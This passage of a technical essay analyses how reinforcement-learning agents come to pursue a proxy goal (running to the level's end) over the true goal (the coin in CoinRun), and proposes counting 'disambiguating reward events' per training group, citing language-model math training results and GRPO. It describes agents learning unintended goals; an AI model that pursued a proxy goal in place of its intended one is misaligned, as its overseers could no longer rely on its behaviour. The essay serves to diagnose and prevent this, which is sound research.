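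For event counts, r should describe the updates instead of the outcomes. An update from taking a coin contains a general lesson about coins, plus deviations caused by the particular level and attempt. r is the level's share of the variance in these deviations. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) similarly divides the variance of language-model updates into differences between tasks and differences between attempts at the same task. For the same total number of attempts, making one attempt at each task gave less noisy updates than making eight attempts at each of fewer tasks.

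When successes are rare, spreading the same number of attempts over more tasks need not reduce the number of events. With 1,600 attempts and a 1% chance of taking the coin, 25 groups of 64 give about 12 events, 200 groups of eight give about 15, and 800 groups of two give about 16. The agent takes the coin only about 16 times in each case, so there can't be more than about 16 events.

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment with 2% of coins moved, the agent played each of the 2,000 altered levels about ten times. If every play had produced an event, and events in the same level had a correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 events would count as about 3,600 independent ones. This figure measures how varied the events are, and repeated events can still affect the agent strongly. Ten events in one level make the agent more likely to take that level's coin, just as repeating a picture helps a network classify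 that picture. But they do less to favour a general rule about coins over a habit specific to the level.

### When an episode is worth more than one example

An episode can supply several events if it contains several decisions between the goals and each has its own reward. Suppose a level has ten forks, each with a coin on one branch and a quicker route to the right-hand end on the other, and touching a coin gives a reward without ending the level. If the agent takes each coin 10% of the time, then over eight attempts it will take both branches at about 57% of the forks, so the level supplies 5.7 events on average. If the events have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 1.7 independent events. If the agent received only the total reward at the end, each attempt would give one number for all ten forks, and most of this benefit would disappear.

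*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes training in which a language model samples several next steps from the same point in a task, and each step gets its own checked reward. A task with five such points has five chances to produce a disambiguating reward event.

Frequent rewards help only if they depend on which goal the agent pursues. The constant reward in Arumugam and colleagues' example does not, and neither do most of the rewards in Keys and Chests.

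Early events can also lead to later ones. If the agent's chance of taking the coin doubles with each pass through the 10,000 tasks, from 1% to 64%, seven passes produce about 730 events, compared with about 110 if the chance stays at 1%. An event in the first pass therefore contributes more than its own update, provided that training on ordinary tasks doesn't undo it. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) similarly recommends keeping tasks with rare successes, because their rewards are likely to become more varied as the model improves, while nearly solved tasks have already passed that stage. In the coin example, the count drops back to about 15 per pass when the agent takes the coin 99% of the time.

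### Does the count predict learning?

Direct evidence would require an experiment on competing goals. The nearest measurements come from language models learning mathematics, where researchers have counted groups with unequal rewards. *Prompt replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reused problems that the model solved about half the time. This reduced the number of groups with equal rewards, increased the average size of the advantages and sped up early gains in accuracy.

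But the number of useful groups explains only part of the differences between problems. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 1,023 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They compared three sets of problems from earlier work, including one labelled "unlearnable" there.

| Problems | Steps with unequal rewards, per problem and run | Rise in average reward per 100 training steps |
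|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.26 | 0.380 |
| Learnable | 3.13 | 0.112 |
| "Unlearnable" | 2.14 | 0.042 |

The "unlearnable" problems did improve, but slowly. They had 41% as many useful steps as the easy problems and improved 11% as fast, so they improved about a quarter as much per useful step. This comparison is rough because a model also learns about one problem by training on others. Still, 35 of 156 hard problems improved slowly despite having at least as many useful steps as the average learnable problem.

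GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarged the updates on the hard problems by about 17% more than those on the easy ones, so it doesn't explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that successes on a hard problem push the network in less consistent directions. The gradients from successful attempts were 2.3 times as similar for easy problems as for the "unlearnable" ones. When Chakma and colleagues used equal numbers of successes for each problem, the ratio fell to 1.5, so having fewer successes to average accounted for only part of the difference in similarity.

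They also trained models after removing different sets of hard problems. One set accounted for about 5% of the useful updates and the other for about 28%, yet the resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems. This suggests that a large change in the count can have a small effect on overall accuracy, but the experiment could not reliably detect effects that small, so the lost updates may still have had some value. If only 200 of 10,000 tasks separate two goals, losing the reward events from those tasks could affect which goal the agent learns much more than it affects overall accuracy.

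### Objections to counting events

The number of events depends on what the agent currently does, so a developer cannot determine it from the dataset alone. *LEEPS* (2026) accordingly calls a task trivial only at a particular training step, when all attempts at it have earned the same reward. Measuring the success rate before training gives a forecast, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that estimates made at intervals lag behind a constantly changing model. The developer therefore has to update the count during training. The dataset still sets an upper limit, since 200 disambiguating tasks with one decision each can supply at most 200 events per pass.

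A harder problem is that the count requires knowing the proxy goal. A developer who doesn't know it can measure only how often rewards differ for any reason. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines such a measure as the fraction of tasks whose attempts earn unequal rewards. If half of the 9,800 ordinary tasks in the example produce unequal rewards, they add 4,900 groups to the 15 that help separate the goals, and the fraction is 49%. It would rise only to 51% if all 200 disambiguating tasks produced an event instead of 15.

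A developer who doesn't know the proxy can sometimes find a candidate by inspecting levels selected by regret. If the agent keeps running past coins in those levels, the developer has a candidate and can start counting disambiguating events. This works less well when the regret estimates are poor. The reward must also be correct in rare situations, because an incorrect reward could produce an event that strengthens the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is correct in these situations but say this may not hold in practice.

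Two runs with equal counts can also produce updates of different strength, partly because GRPO's updates are weaker when a group has few successes or few failures. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves an upper limit on the size of these updates that shrinks in the same way. The weights f and c account only for noise and credit, but a developer could add a factor for this effect if the strength of individual updates matters. None of these weights captures the differences between problems that Chakma and colleagues found, so the weighted count is better suited to comparing runs on similar tasks than to predicting how fast an agent will learn.

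The value of a labelled example also varies, as the waterbird experiments showed, so no fixed number of examples equals one event. A fairer comparison gives the same agent either a label or an event at the same stage of training. When the agent takes the coin 1% of the time, a label pushes toward it with a strength of 0.99, and a GRPO group with one success in eight pushes with a strength of 0.33. When it takes the coin half the time, a label and an evenly split group both push with a strength of 0.5. By this measure, an event teaches between a third as much as a label and the same amount, before allowing for noise and credit assignment. Most of the disadvantage of reinforcement learning at 1% comes from the 185 groups that contain no event.

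### Two other measures

*Total regret* is the total return the agent loses over all its attempts at disambiguating tasks. *Mutual information* measures how much the agent's actions reveal about the rewards that follow. The table compares both with the event count for the 200 disambiguating tasks, assuming 1,600 attempts, a gap of 1 and no noise.

| Chance of taking the coin | Events | Total regret | Mutual information, in bits |
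|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1% | 15 | 1,584 | 129 |
| 50% | 198 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 15 | 16 | 129 |

Regret is highest when the agent never takes the coin and so has no successes to learn from. It measures how much the agent could still gain, which helps in deciding which tasks need more training, but it doesn't show whether that training is working. The event count indicates how often the agent gets a chance to learn the difference. The count is the same at success rates of 1% and 99%, so a developer also needs the success rate or the regret to tell whether the agent is still following the proxy or has mastered the task.

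Mutual information also can't distinguish 1% from 99%, but it has a firmer mathematical basis. It accounts for noise and for rewards with many values without a separate weight. However, it includes everything about the agent's actions that affects the return, such as how well it dodges enemies, so a developer who cares about competing goals would still have to isolate the decision between them. An agent would also have to learn the full distribution of returns after each action, and Arumugam and colleagues leave open how to use the measure in existing training methods.

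At a 1% success rate, mutual information may also overstate what a policy-gradient method learns. Some of the 129 bits come from the many failures, which barely change the policy. Counting events is cruder, but it more closely matches what these methods use.

### What a developer could log

To estimate the number of disambiguating events, a developer would first mark the tasks in which an agent can earn less by pursuing a suspected proxy than by pursuing the true goal. In CoinRun, these are the levels where the coin is away from the end. For each attempt, the training program would record the task, the return, which goal the agent's behaviour fitted at the deciding action, and whether something unrelated, such as an enemy, ended the attempt. A group of attempts contains a disambiguating event if it includes both behaviours and the difference between them leads to different rewards.

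Recording behaviour and reward separately can reveal tasks that only seem useful. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with tools, the model might search the web needlessly in some attempts at a mathematics problem and not in others, yet earn the same reward either way. That problem would then supply no disambiguating reward events about needless searching.

The developer can estimate f from the same log by comparing the average rewards of attempts that took the coin and attempts that ran past it, then dividing the variance this difference explains by the total variance in the group. Estimating c also requires the advantages of individual actions. For a learner with a critic, the developer could divide the difference in advantage between taking and passing the coin by the difference in return. For a method that credits all actions alike, the number of uncertain actions gives a rough value.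 With task labels, the developer can apply the correction for repeated events, but estimating its correlation r requires comparing gradients from the same task with gradients from different tasks, perhaps on a small sample.

It helps to record whether attempts diverged before the reward arrived. In the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found a correlation of up to 0.42 between how much eight attempts had diverged partway through and how much their final rewards varied. This correlation is too weak for divergence to replace the rewards, since attempts can take different routes to the same result. But if all eight attempts make the same choice at the deciding action, the group can't produce a disambiguating reward event, whatever happens later.

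The developer should pool the attempts across tasks, because eight attempts give little information about any one task. Chakma and colleagues labelled problems as hard when the model solved at most 10% of its attempts. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, two such sets shared only 63% to 73% of their combined problems, and they projected that 90% overlap would take 242 attempts per problem. Of 218 problems set aside for earning no reward during training, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

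Pooled counts are more reliable. In the example with 10,000 tasks, an agent with a 1% success rate would take the coin about 16 times in 1,600 attempts, give or take 4. If it never took the coin in those attempts, its true success rate would probably be below 0.2%, and the developer would know that the 200 disambiguating tasks were teaching the agent almost nothing through comparisons between attempts.
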